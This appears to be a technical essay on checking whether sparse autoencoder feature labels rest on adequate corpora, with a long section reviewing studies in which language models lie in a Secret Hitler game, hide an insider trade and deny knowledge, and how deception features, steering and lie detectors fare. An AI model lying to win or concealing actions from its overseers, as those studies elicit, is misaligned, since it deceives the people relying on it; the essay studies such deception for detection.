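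For one feature in layer 18, Neuronpedia had 45 stored examples, most of them showing the English word "the". The scan found 22 tokens that activate the feature, none of which appeared in the stored examples. The strongest were "InThe" at 40.25 and "inthe" at 29.00, followed by "Nei" (21.75), "Nella" (17.75) and "Nel" (15.25), all Italian for "in the". Related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew also activated it. A label about the word "the" would not have covered most of these tokens.

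Liu and colleagues caution that the 22 tokens may still occur in the underlying corpus, since they are only known to be missing from the stored examples. The problem could therefore be how Neuronpedia selects examples rather than the text it searches. Liu and colleagues also don't give activations for the stored examples, so we can't conclude from this case that the corpus fell short of the strong range. Perhaps the feature fired just as strongly on "the" in "in the", and the explainer gave too little weight to the word before it. Running the feature on ordinary Italian and English text would help settle this.

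Another feature in the same layer never fired in the first scan, but it did when the researchers put "Despite" before the gap. A failed scan is therefore weak evidence that a feature cannot fire.

| Text before the gap | Tokens tried | Tokens that activate the feature | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 255,994 | 0 | 0 |
| "Despite" | 50,000, chosen at random | 4 | 7.75 |
| "Despite" | 255,994 | 39 | 9.75 |

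The feature activated most strongly on "Despite soundness" and almost as strongly on "Despite flawless". A scan of single tokens can't find a feature that needs two words, and trying every pair of tokens would take about 66 billion inputs, so a person or program has to guess the context.

Labels written from probing alone also start out worse. Liu and colleagues score a label by whether new sentences that fit it activate the feature and near misses do not. On 100 features, the initial labels scored 73% with probing and 82% with Neuronpedia's examples. After an AI agent refined them, the scores rose to 88.5% and 91.4%. The remaining gap came from sentences that fit the label but did not activate the feature, possibly because a token can activate a feature at the very start of a passage but not mid-sentence.

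### Imitating the known examples

Another approach is to have a language model write more text like the examples already found. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) searched 2 million tokens and collected each feature's ten strongest activating snippets, plus five others sampled with a preference for high activations. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts with the same properties as the snippets. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activated it.

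Most features had high sensitivity. The average was between 0.85 and 0.87 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with about a million features, and between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000. But a high label score did not guarantee high sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9 in one large dictionary, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

Eight features with label scores above 0.9 had a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, Tian and colleagues suspect a flaw in the test, because the generated passages had no context before the words meant to activate the feature. Ten texts are also a small sample. A feature that fires on a quarter of similar texts would have about a 6% chance of firing on none of the ten.

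The generated texts seem to be good imitations. Among those that failed to activate a feature, human annotators in a blind comparison judged 79% to be indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of held-out real examples.

A label such as "watermelons" implies that the feature fires on watermelons in general, not just in the passages the explainer saw. Sensitivity tests this kind of generalization, although the procedure doesn't use a label. If the feature doesn't fire on new passages about watermelons, the label is too broad, even if it fits the old ones. In early trials, adding automatic labels to the prompt made the generated text less likely to activate the feature, which Tian and colleagues attribute to labels that were too general or imprecise.

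The test reveals little about the corpus because the new texts copy whatever the corpus contained. The transit feature, for instance, also fires weakly on assembly instructions. If the corpus yields 15 passages about through-holes, the language model will write ten more about through-holes. The feature may fire weakly on all ten and get a perfect sensitivity of 1, even though nobody tried a passage about trains. Low sensitivity doesn't show that the corpus is at fault either. A mathematics feature, for example, may not fire on algebra because the dictionary has a separate algebra feature that fires instead.

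Tian and colleagues count any activation above zero, but recording its strength would make the test more useful here. If imitations of the known examples often exceed the observed maximum by a wide margin, the corpus probably missed stronger passages on the same subject. The test would also need to include rarer features, because Tian and colleagues left out any feature with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens. They also left out features that often stopped firing when the examples were shortened. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled from the large dictionary remained.

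### Starting from what the feature does

If a feature has never fired, there is nothing to imitate. But the SAE's decoder still contains the vector $v_f$ that the feature would add to the model's internal state, and this gives some idea of which words the feature promotes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compute a score for every token in the vocabulary:

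$$s = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

One method applies LayerNorm, the model's final rescaling step, to the feature's vector and multiplies the result by $W_U$, the matrix that turns the model's last internal vector into scores for the next token. An explainer then writes a description from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. In a second method, the researchers hold the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts, and record which tokens' scores change most. Neither method requires a passage on which the feature fires.

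They used both methods to look for inputs that would activate 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia's data listed as dead. For each feature, a language model wrote 150 sentences from the descriptions, and a program assembled 1,450 strings from the listed tokens. At least one of these inputs activated 576 of the features, or 31%. The split was very uneven, with 491 from dictionaries trained on the model's main internal state and only 85 from dictionaries trained on the output of its MLP layers, which are one of the two main kinds of layer. (The paper gives these as 62% and 9.1%, but those percentages imply a total of about 1,726 features, so the counts are safer to use.)

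This is far more than ordinary text would produce by chance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put Neuronpedia's sample at 25,000 passages of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. By the rule of three, a feature that never activated in that sample probably activates less than once per million tokens. The inputs for each feature total about 13,000 tokens, and the same amount of ordinary text should activate at most about one in a hundred of these features.

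How much the output descriptions contributed is less clear. For 423 of the 576 features, a single token after the opening token was enough, so a scan of the whole vocabulary would have found all of these without any information about outputs. The descriptions matter more for the other 153 features, including 70 that responded to a sentence from the language model. For example, a line about player agency and branching narratives activated a feature described as "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics".

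A feature that fires on a token directly after the opening token may fire only in that position. Neuronpedia's sample has 25,000 such positions, one per passage, so the feature could look dead in the corpus and have no role in ordinary text even though it can fire. Placing the same token in the middle of several sentences would show whether the position matters. Any activation above zero counted as a revival, so the experiment shows that these features can fire but doesn't establish their strong range.

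What a feature promotes can also differ from what activates it. Liu and colleagues compared descriptions of the two for 215 features where both descriptions were well supported. The descriptions were equivalent for only 29% of the features, different but related for 64%, and not clearly connected for 7%. One feature in the related group responds to tourism and promotes destination names such as Malibu and Kauai, while one in the unconnected group responds to "progress" and promotes British words like "whilst". An output description would therefore be an unreliable label for what activates a feature, but it is often close enough to suggest inputs worth trying.

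### Searching for the strongest input

Researchers can also search for strong inputs directly, using the model's gradients. A method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which comes from research on attacking language models, starts with an arbitrary prompt. It estimates how much each possible token swap would raise the activation, tests a batch of promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. The result is usually gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a penalty for unlikely text, so that the search maximizes

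$$f(t) - \lambda H(t)$$

where $f(t)$ is the activation on prompt $t$, $H(t)$ is the average cross-entropy per token, which is high when the model finds the text improbable, and $\lambda$ sets how much fluency counts. Running the search with several values of $\lambda$ gives prompts that range from readable with modest activations to garbled with high ones.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method and two variants to 205 hand-picked SAE features from two models. In one variant, GPT-4o periodically rewrites the candidate prompts. In the other, the search keeps the tokens that activate the feature most, and a second model fills in text around them. Each of the three versions found prompts within a set range of fluency that activated the feature more strongly than any stored example for 95% to 97% of features. GPT-4o alone, given the feature's label and stored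 examples, did this for only 17%, which suggests that a label and a few examples are a poor guide to a feature's strongest inputs.

Some of these prompts also suggested a different label. One feature's stored examples were mostly about recent celebrities, but the search got stronger activations with famous people from the past. The search, unlike GPT-4o, also found that another feature with a misleading description fired mostly on the number "1".

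If a search beats the stored maximum for 19 features out of 20, beating it isn't enough to show that a corpus is bad, since almost every corpus would fail that test. A researcher also needs to look at the size of the margin and whether the new prompt is about a different subject from the stored examples. She could run the same search on common features whose corpus maximum is already close to the reference maximum. If those searches typically end at 1.5 times the corpus maximum, a ratio of 1.5 for a rare feature is no evidence of a gap in the corpus, while a ratio of 4 deserves attention. Graham and colleagues left out features that fire on fewer than one token in 100,000, so their results don't show how well the search works for the rarest features.

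A failed search is weak evidence even with a good algorithm. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested several methods on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B. Its own method builds prompts from likely next tokens, then improves several separate groups of them so that one early success doesn't displace the rest. This method reached a higher activation than Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 70% of features. The paper also ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient repeatedly from the same starting prompt on 50 mostly difficult features, and the final activations typically differed by 20% of the strongest stored activation. One run could therefore end below the corpus maximum when another would have exceeded it.

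Each search takes about 80 seconds on one GPU, so searching a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 15 days. Running the search is practical for a few hundred features of interest, and a vocabulary scan can cover the rest.

### Does a strong artificial input mean anything?

The main objection to these methods is that artificial text may activate a feature strongly without being related to what the feature represents. This could happen in at least two ways. Because features overlap, a string of unrelated tokens could push the model's internal vector slightly toward the feature from several directions at once. Odd text could also make that vector longer. Suppose a feature has weights of length 1 and a constant of −4. A natural passage whose vector has a length of 60 and a cosine of 0.4 with those weights gives an activation of 20. An artificial passage with a length of 120 and a cosine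 of 0.25 gives 26, although its vector is less aligned with the weights. Comparing the cosines as well as the activations would show when a longer vector is responsible.

Some evidence suggests that such artifacts are not typical. Cardoso and colleagues had three people, one of them an author, rate prompts for 60 features on a five-point scale. Prompts with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret, and those that exceeded the stored maximum mostly showed a clear pattern, even when the search had no fluency penalty. A moderate penalty did not significantly change the ratings, and stronger penalties lowered activations. This suggests searching without a penalty first, then looking for a readable version.

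However, the raters could see an explanation of each feature and its strongest stored examples, so they were mostly judging whether a prompt fit a known pattern. If a feature's stored examples are all weak, that pattern may be wrong. For example, raters who saw stored examples about through-holes would give a prompt about trains a poor rating, even if trains activate the feature most strongly.

Fluency is a useful but loose check. Graham and colleagues accept prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human writing. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, the model assigns tokens a typical probability of about one in 20 in a prompt at the lower limit and one in 8,000 in a prompt at the upper limit. Plenty of strange text falls within this range, so someone still has to read the prompts.

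Paraphrasing a passage helps show whether a feature responds to meaning or to particular words. If a passage about a ferry timetable activates the feature at 18, a researcher can reword it five times and check whether the activation stays high. If it does, the feature is probably responding to the meaning. If it drops to 3, the feature may depend on particular words, which isn't necessarily a fault. Liu and colleagues found a feature that responds to "endforeach", a keyword in the programming language PHP, which a paraphrase would remove. For such a feature, it is better to keep the word and vary the context. They put "endforeach" in six templates, and it was the most strongly activating token in five and the second strongest in the other, with activations between 23 and 33. The stored examples did not include "endforeach".

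The best check is to look for natural passages of the same kind. This is much better than adding more random web text, because the researcher knows from the constructed input what to search for. For the "in the" feature, she could run the model on a few hundred Italian pages. If ordinary Italian sentences activate the feature far above its observed maximum, she no longer needs the artificial input as evidence. She can raise the reference maximum, add Italian text to the labeling corpus and write a new label. If a million tokens of Italian produce no strong firing, then by the rule of three, strong firings in such text are probably rarer than 3 in a million, provided they don't come in clusters. The artificial input may then be unrepresentative of natural text, or she may have misunderstood why it activated the feature.

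Even a natural passage that activates the feature much more strongly than anything in the corpus doesn't always mean that the label is wrong. A paragraph that names the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence might do this, and "Golden Gate Bridge" would still be the right label. The label is in doubt when the stronger passages are about something it doesn't cover.

High-level features are harder to test this way because most of these inputs are very short. Cardoso and colleagues, for instance, used prompts of about ten tokens. A prompt that short can mention a lie but has little room to set up a situation in which the model has a reason to tell one. A better test for a deception feature would be a longer interaction, such as a game the model can win by lying.

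## What transcripts of deception show about labeled features

A direct way to test a deception label is to record the feature's activation while a model lies. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Secret Agenda*, using a game in which lying is the easiest way to win. Features with labels about deception mostly did not activate. Several different faults would produce this result, so it is weaker evidence against the labels than it looks. A labeling corpus that missed the features' strong activation range is one of the less likely faults.

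### The game

The game is a simplified version of Secret Hitler, a party game about hidden loyalties. Three of the five players are Liberals. The other two, a Fascist and the Fascist Leader, win if the group elects the Leader president within ten rounds. The model plays the Leader. It gets a prewritten record of the earlier rounds and takes over in round six, when it is a candidate and two players demand to know its party. One of them will treat silence as a confession. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces this, and the incoming president can pardon it. The model can tell the truth and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal and perhaps win.

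All 38 models in the study lied at least once. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and a model that lies in one game out of five has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten games. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with two lies in ten games, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. The prompt also opens with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, and DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that this rules out claims about spontaneous deception.

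The exact rate hardly matters for a test of features, because the researcher needs only clear lies. The game provides them because the prompt states the model's role, so the researcher knows that the model's claim to be a Liberal is false.

### Four silent features and one active one

DeLeeuw and colleagues searched the feature labels in Gemma Scope for keywords such as "deception" and "falsehood", then checked whether the matching features fired on the lies.

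| Feature | Label | During most lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Silent |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Silent |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Silent |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Silent |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Active |

The first four features also did not activate on selected examples from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid an insider trade from its managers. In those examples, Gemma was reading another model's lie rather than lying itself.

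The paper reports whether the features fired but not how strongly, so it gives no ratio to the maximum in the labeling corpus. It also doesn't name the layer, and a feature's number alone doesn't identify it because every dictionary numbers its features from zero. On Neuronpedia, feature 14971 in layer 22 of Gemma 2 9B has the label "names of locations and geographical places", so it clearly isn't the one in the table. The secrecy feature is probably number 5665 in layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, which Neuronpedia labels as being about secrecy and deception in interactions and relationships, but that match is based only on the wording. Without the model and layer, a reader can't look up the stored examples for the other four features or compare their maxima with anything.

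The labels and the activations may also come from different dictionaries. DeLeeuw and colleagues write in an appendix that they took feature numbers from one set of dictionaries and that their notebook used "the IT version of the SAE", meaning one for the instruction-tuned chat model. If the labels belong to a dictionary for the base model, then number 14971 in the chat version is an unrelated feature, and its failure to fire is not evidence about the label. The wording leaves this open. The same appendix calls features 14971, 1741 and 5665 "consistently flagged", which could mean either that the keyword search found them or that they fired. If they fired, the appendix contradicts the main text.

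The one active feature, 5665, needs a control. Players in this game have hidden roles and accuse each other of hidden agendas, so a secrecy feature should fire whether or not the candidate lies. A researcher could change the line that assigns the role, so that the model really is a Liberal, and run the same speech again. "I am a Liberal" would then be true. If the feature fires just as strongly, it is responding to the game rather than the lie.

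### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for a silent deception feature imply different ratios of the feature's highest activation on the lying speech to its observed maximum in the labeling corpus.

| Explanation | Ratio on the lie | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus reached only weak firings of a feature for lying | Above 1, perhaps far above | Much weaker firing when the same speech is true |
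| The feature tracks talk about deception | Near 0 | A ratio near 1 on honest text about lies |
| The SAE has no feature for the act | Near 0 for all deception labels | No single feature separates true from false speeches |
| The transcript's format suppresses the feature | Near 0 in the game format | A higher ratio for the same exchange in plain prose |
| The label belongs to another dictionary | Unrelated to the label | Silence even on the word "deception" |

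The first row describes the problem that would most concern someone checking a labeling corpus, but the four silent features can't be examples of it. If a corpus had missed the strong range of a feature for lying, the feature would fire harder on a lie than on anything in the corpus. A silent feature doesn't fire on these lies at all, so its ratio is zero. Its label may still be wrong, and its strong range may be in some other kind of text, but adding game lies of this sort to the corpus would not reach that range.

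A badly labeled feature for lying probably wouldn't have "deception" in its label, so a keyword search would miss it. The explainer would have been given only weak activations on something else, and might have labeled the feature "campaign speeches" or "formal statements". Finding it requires running the whole dictionary on matched true and false speeches and ignoring the labels until the end.

The second row seems the most natural reading of many published labels. Neuronpedia has a Gemma 2 2B feature labeled "words related to deception and betrayal". A Gemma 2 9B feature there has two labels from different explainers, one about betrayal and deception "in a narrative context" and the other about words and phrases that describe betraying or manipulating people. Read literally, these labels imply that neither feature should fire on "I am a Liberal". The labels could be accurate, and it would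 be a mistake to expect a feature about stories to detect lies.

Templeton and colleagues draw this distinction between knowing about lies and lying. They stress that their work doesn't show that any of the deception-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet is useful for safety. The examples they print for a neighboring feature, on self-improving AI, show people discussing the idea. A feature with such examples could just track a topic of conversation, and only a transcript of an AI system doing what the people discuss would show whether it tracks more.

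This explanation is easy to check because the game's full prompt uses the word "deception" at least three times, including in the rule against lying. A feature for talk about deception should activate on those uses but not during the speech. If it doesn't activate on the rule either, the researcher should suspect that she has the wrong feature.

### Why ordinary labeling text would miss this lie

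Passage length can affect both a feature's activation and its label. The passages that Neuronpedia lists for Gemma Scope are 128 tokens long. In the game, the line that assigns the model the role of Fascist Leader comes before the five rounds of play, well over 1,000 words before the speech, so no 128-token passage can contain both. If someone added thousands of these games to the labeling corpus and cut them into passages of that length, the model would process each speech without the assigned role. Nothing in the passage would show that the speaker was lying, so we would not expect a feature for lying to fire. A larger corpus doesn't help here unless the passages are also much longer.

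The corpus contains some real deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues report that about 0.16% of the Pile is emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. If the 4.7 million tokens that Neuronpedia lists for one Gemma Scope dictionary follow the same proportions, about 7,500 of them are Enron email, or roughly 60 passages. Most of those are presumably ordinary office mail, and it is hard for either a person or a language model to recognize a misleading email from a short extract.

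A speech is short and gives a feature few chances to fire, so the ratio should compare equal numbers of firings from the speech and the corpus. Gemma Scope also sets any value below a feature's learned cutoff to zero. If the cutoff is 4, a feature that reaches 3.9 looks the same as one that didn't respond at all. Recording the value before the cutoff is applied would tell them apart.

### Turning the features up and down

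DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying by steering, which means changing a feature's activation while the model writes. They used Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from Goodfire, and steered on a scale from −1, which suppresses a feature completely, to +1, which maximizes it. To avoid political bias, they renamed the teams Snails and Slugs. They tried more than 100 features, but the Slugs' leader kept claiming to be a Snail. It lied whether the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. Steering a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

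This adds less than it seems to. If the deception features were already inactive, as the ones in Gemma mostly were, suppressing them changes nothing, and turning them up can't show much when the model is already lying. The banana feature isn't quite a fair comparison, because it controls talk about bananas. An equivalent test would check whether suppressing a deception feature stops the model from talking about deception, and a feature of the kind in the second row of the table might well pass.

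There were three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence.
- Maximizing "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
- Maximizing "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

The apology feature's label is about linking words, but the steered text suggests that the feature has more to do with official statements of regret. An explainer might write such a label from weak or unrepresentative firings. However, an extreme steering setting can make a model behave oddly for many reasons, and this was one feature out of more than 100.

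Steering strength can also depend on the labeling corpus. Templeton and colleagues set features to multiples of their observed maximum activation, such as five times the maximum for a feature about sycophantic praise. If a feature's maximum in the corpus were only a third of its maximum on other natural text, five times the observed maximum would be less than twice the higher one. If Goodfire's scale works in a similar way, some of the features set to +1 may not have been steered very strongly.

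### Classifiers that separate lies

Other experiments have used SAE features to separate deceptive answers from truthful ones, sometimes quite well. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduces DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. In one, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

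For one of their lie detectors, Cundy and Gleave searched the descriptions of SAE features for words such as "lie" and "deceit" and kept 1,598 features. They took each feature's highest, lowest and average activation over an answer and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on these numbers. Its AUC was 0.903, meaning that it scored a random deceptive answer above a random truthful one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same type of classifier trained on the model's raw activations reached 0.993. The raw-activation classifier still did better with only 300 training examples, even though choosing features related to deception in advance might be expected to help when there is little training data.

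An AUC of 0.903 seems to vindicate the labels, but the classifier never uses them once the features have been chosen. It computes

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_i w_i a_i$$

where $a_i$ are the pooled activations and the weights $w_i$ come from the training examples. A feature that has nothing to do with lying can still get a large weight if it happens to fire more on one kind of answer, and a feature that fires less on lies gets a negative weight.

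Many feeble features can also add up to a good classifier. Suppose each feature's average on lies differs from its average on truths by $d$ standard deviations. For $k$ independent features with bell-shaped values,

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(d\sqrt{k/2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $d$ is 0.2, a single feature has an AUC of 0.56, barely above chance, and 100 of them together have an AUC of 0.92. Real features are correlated, so it would take more of them, but Cundy and Gleave had 1,598. Their result is compatible with a dictionary in which no single feature deserves the label "deception". Training the same classifier on 1,598 features chosen at random would show how much the labels contributed, and neither of their two comparisons includes this.

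In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted the answers into those that made the trade, those that only found it and those that refused. They then looked for the features whose average activation differed most between trading and refusing. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. The top features were labeled "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". None of these labels mentions deception, and all of them make sense if one group of answers contains trade orders and the other doesn't. Making an illegal trade also isn't the same as lying about it. With about 65,000 features, around four would differ by more than four standard errors by chance, so the top features need checking on new prompts.

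### Different lies, different features

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared raw activations with SAE features on lies of a different kind from those in the training data. They used Gemma 2 27B with a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 features, trained classifiers on 1,000 DolusChat examples and tested them on four other sets of lies. The table gives AUCs for logistic regression. The last two columns are for classifiers trained on half of each test set, using the model's activations after it was asked whether its last answer was deceptive.

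| Lie | DolusChat, raw | DolusChat, SAE | Same set, raw | Same set, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

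In the DolusChat columns, classifiers on SAE features and on raw activations score nearly the same, but mostly where neither works, so these columns are weak evidence about what the SAE preserves. The other columns are better evidence, and in them SAE features do about as well as raw activations when the classifier trains on the right kind of lie. So this SAE seems to keep most of the usable information about these lies, though perhaps spread over many features.

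This casts some doubt on the idea that SAEs discard information about deception. It may also explain the gap that Cundy and Gleave found. They used only features with deception-related descriptions and did worse than with raw activations, while Moustafa and colleagues used the whole dictionary and did almost as well as with raw activations. Some of the useful information may be in features whose labels never mention deception. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in model, layer and method, but it would be easy to test by running both selections on the same data.

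An AUC of 0.31 is worse than guessing, meaning the classifier usually gave the false denials lower deception scores than the truthful answers. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a direct fabrication and a safety-driven denial in opposite ways. They acknowledge that the large difference between the training and test prompts may also be responsible. Either way, it would be risky to label a feature "deception" because it fires strongly on examples of one kind of lie. When Moustafa and colleagues trained separately on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, no single type worked best across the test sets, and mixing all three was never best.

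### Features that follow the instruction to lie

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports the clearest on-off behavior. Long, Fu and colleagues asked chat models to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" with one word, "True" or "False". One system prompt told the model to be honest, one was neutral, and one told it to be dishonest and assess the statement incorrectly. They then ranked SAE features by the difference in average activation between the honest and dishonest prompts, without using labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, some of the top features were nearly binary. One in layer 16 was active almost only under the honest prompt, and one in layer 32 fired strongly under the dishonest prompt but not the honest one.

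These features may well be responding to the instruction. One prompt uses the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", while another uses "honest" and "truthful". Long and colleagues measured activations at the last token before the answer, when the model had not yet lied. The models also didn't always follow the instruction. On the set of general claims that produced the near-binary features, Llama answered correctly 77% of the time under the honest prompt and 30% of the time under the dishonest one. A feature for giving a false answer should be off for much of that 30%, so an almost clean split between the two prompts fits a feature for the instruction better.

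The existing data could settle whether each feature tracks only the instruction. Within the dishonest condition, one can compare the statements Llama judged wrongly with those it judged correctly. The instruction is the same in both groups, so a feature that tracks only the instruction should fire equally in each. Llama also made mistakes when told to be truthful, so some of the wrong answers will be honest mistakes, which would reduce any difference between the groups but not remove it.

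### Starting from the behavior

Templeton and colleagues mostly searched for safety-relevant features by starting with prompts. They gave the model several prompts about a concept, kept the features that fired on all of them, and removed those that also fired on contrasting prompts. Claude wrote some of the prompt sets, including one of AIs pretending to be good. The researchers used the automatic labels as a quick guide to what the remaining features might be.

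The same procedure works with transcripts and, unlike a keyword search, can find features whose labels don't mention deception. Matched pairs are the best material, such as the Liberal speech with the speaker's role changed so that the same words are true in one version and false in the other. Pairs from different settings are much more useful than repeats of one game, because a feature that responds only to Fascists claiming to be Liberals would pass every repeat of that game.

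The number of pairs can be quite small. A feature that is unrelated to lying and equally likely to fire harder on either version has a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing harder on the lie in all of 10 independent pairs. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, about 16 would do this by chance with 10 pairs, and probably none with 20. The researcher can then look up the labels of the features that fire harder on the lie in every pair, and compare their activations on the lies with their corpus maxima. A feature labeled as being about campaign speeches that reaches three times its corpus maximum on the lies would be a good example of a corpus missing a feature's strong range.

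## A worked adequacy check for one dictionary

A researcher can combine these measurements into one procedure. She scans the labeling corpus and a larger reference pool, writes a short record for each feature, and applies a rule to decide whether to label the feature now or look for more text first.

All counts and activations in this example are invented. The dictionary has 131,072 features and belongs to a model with 9 billion parameters. The labeling corpus contains 100 million tokens, a quarter each from news, encyclopedia articles, forums and code. The reference pool contains 1.2 billion tokens, divided equally among those four sources plus books and chat transcripts. Both use the same context length and special tokens.

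She checks three features. One is common and fires on dates. Another is rare and fires on lighthouses. The third is also rare, and it fires weakly on correction and retraction notices in the labeling corpus but much more strongly in the chat transcripts when an assistant admits that it made up a source.

### One pass over the text

The reference bins are fractions of the reference maximum, which the researcher doesn't know until the scan is over. She could save every firing and sort them afterwards, but at 50 active features per token, the pool produces 60 billion firings, which take up 480 GB at 8 bytes each. Paulo and colleagues report averages of 30 to 66 active features per token for dictionaries of this size, depending on the layer.

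Counts and small samples are enough. After each document, the program does the following for every feature that fired in it:

1. Add the number of firings to the feature's total for that source.
2. Take the feature's highest activation in the document. If it is among the 20 highest so far, put the passage on the feature's top list and drop the weakest one.
3. Find the bin that this activation falls into, add one to the bin's count, and consider the passage for the bin's reservoir, which is a random sample of at most ten passages.

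The bins are spaced logarithmically, with each upper edge about 1.41 times the lower one. Twenty bins cover the range from 0.1 to 102, and they describe a feature that peaks at 6 about as precisely as one that peaks at 60.

After the scan, the researcher compares these bins with the reference maximum. The lighthouse feature has a reference maximum of 20, so its strong range starts at 10, inside the bin from 9.05 to 12.8. That bin contains 20 documents from the labeling corpus. Seven of the ten passages in its reservoir are at 10 or above, so she estimates that 14 of the 20 documents are strong. The next bin up has 17 more, for a total of about 31 strong documents.

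### Reservoir sampling

The number of passages that will fall into a bin isn't known in advance, so the program can't just keep every hundredth one. *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (Vitter, 1985) describes a simple method that Vitter credits to Alan Waterman. The first ten passages go into the reservoir. After $t$ passages, the next one enters with probability $10/(t+1)$ and replaces one of the ten at random.

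At every point, each passage so far has the same chance of being in the reservoir. Suppose that chance is $10/t$ after $t$ passages. A passage in the reservoir survives the next step with probability $t/(t+1)$, so its chance becomes

$$\frac{10}{t} \times \frac{t}{t+1} = \frac{10}{t+1}$$

which is the same as the newcomer's chance.

Replacements soon become rare. By Vitter's formula, a bin that receives 100,000 passages makes only about 92 replacements. His faster versions calculate how many passages to skip before the next replacement, so they don't have to draw a random number for every passage.

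In another version, the researcher gives every passage a random number and keeps the ten with the lowest numbers. This is convenient when several machines share the scan, because the researcher can combine their reservoirs and again keep the lowest ten.

Each feature needs up to 220 slots, 20 for the top list and 200 for the reservoirs. If each slot holds a pointer to the passage instead of its text, the position, the activation and the random number take 16 bytes, and the whole dictionary takes about 0.46 GB. Explainers usually see each token's activation too, and storing 32 of these per slot at one byte each raises the total to 1.4 GB. In 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind the Delphi pipeline, tried drawing an explainer's examples at random from each feature's top 200. Extending the top lists to 200 would bring the total to 2.5 GB, which still fits easily in memory.

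Saving the model's internal vectors would take much more storage than saving the text. *Llama Scope* (2024) gives the vectors' size as about 8,000 bytes per token for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 2 bytes for text, so the vectors for 1.2 billion tokens would take about 10 TB. It makes more sense to keep the text and rerun the model if necessary.

### The record for each feature

The table gives the results for the labeling corpus. Only the reference maximum comes from the pool.

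| | Dates | Lighthouses | Retractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firings | 200,000 | 400 | 500 |
| Documents with a firing | 40,000 | 250 | 400 |
| Strong documents | about 5,000 | about 31 | 0 |
| Distinct strong passages in storage | 41 | 24 | 0 |
| Sources with strong passages | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Observed maximum | 29 | 17 | 6.8 |
| Reference maximum | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Observed over reference | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.34 |

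Distinct passages are those left after removing near-copies, such as a press release that appears on several news sites. The retraction feature fires more often and in more documents than the lighthouse feature, so a check based on firing counts would rate it as better covered.

The researcher then applies this rule:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Label | At least 20 distinct strong passages, from at least two sources, and a ratio of at least 0.75 |
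| Label, stating the range covered | At least 5 distinct strong passages, but not everything in the row above |
| Search more tokens | Fewer than 5 distinct strong passages, and no clear gap when firings are equal |
| Add targeted text | Fewer than 5 distinct strong passages, and a clear gap when firings are equal |

The date and lighthouse features both get a label. The retraction feature has no strong passages in the labeling corpus, so its verdict depends on comparing equal numbers of documents where it fires. It fires in 400 documents of the labeling corpus, never strongly, and in 400 of the pool's chat transcripts, 12 of them strongly. If strong firings were equally likely in both sets, the chance that all 12 would be in chats is 1 in 4,096. More news and code probably won't help, so she should add chat transcripts.

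In a dictionary of 131,072 features, a 1 in 4,096 chance of a false alarm per feature could still produce about 30 false alarms. These do little harm, since they only lead to adding text that the features didn't need. Missing a real gap is worse because the wrong label stays in place.

She can use the 12 strong chats from the pool now, but the explainer takes 20, and none would be left for scoring. If she has to publish before finding more, the label should include the activation range it covers, for example "correction and retraction notices, seen up to 34% of the reference maximum".

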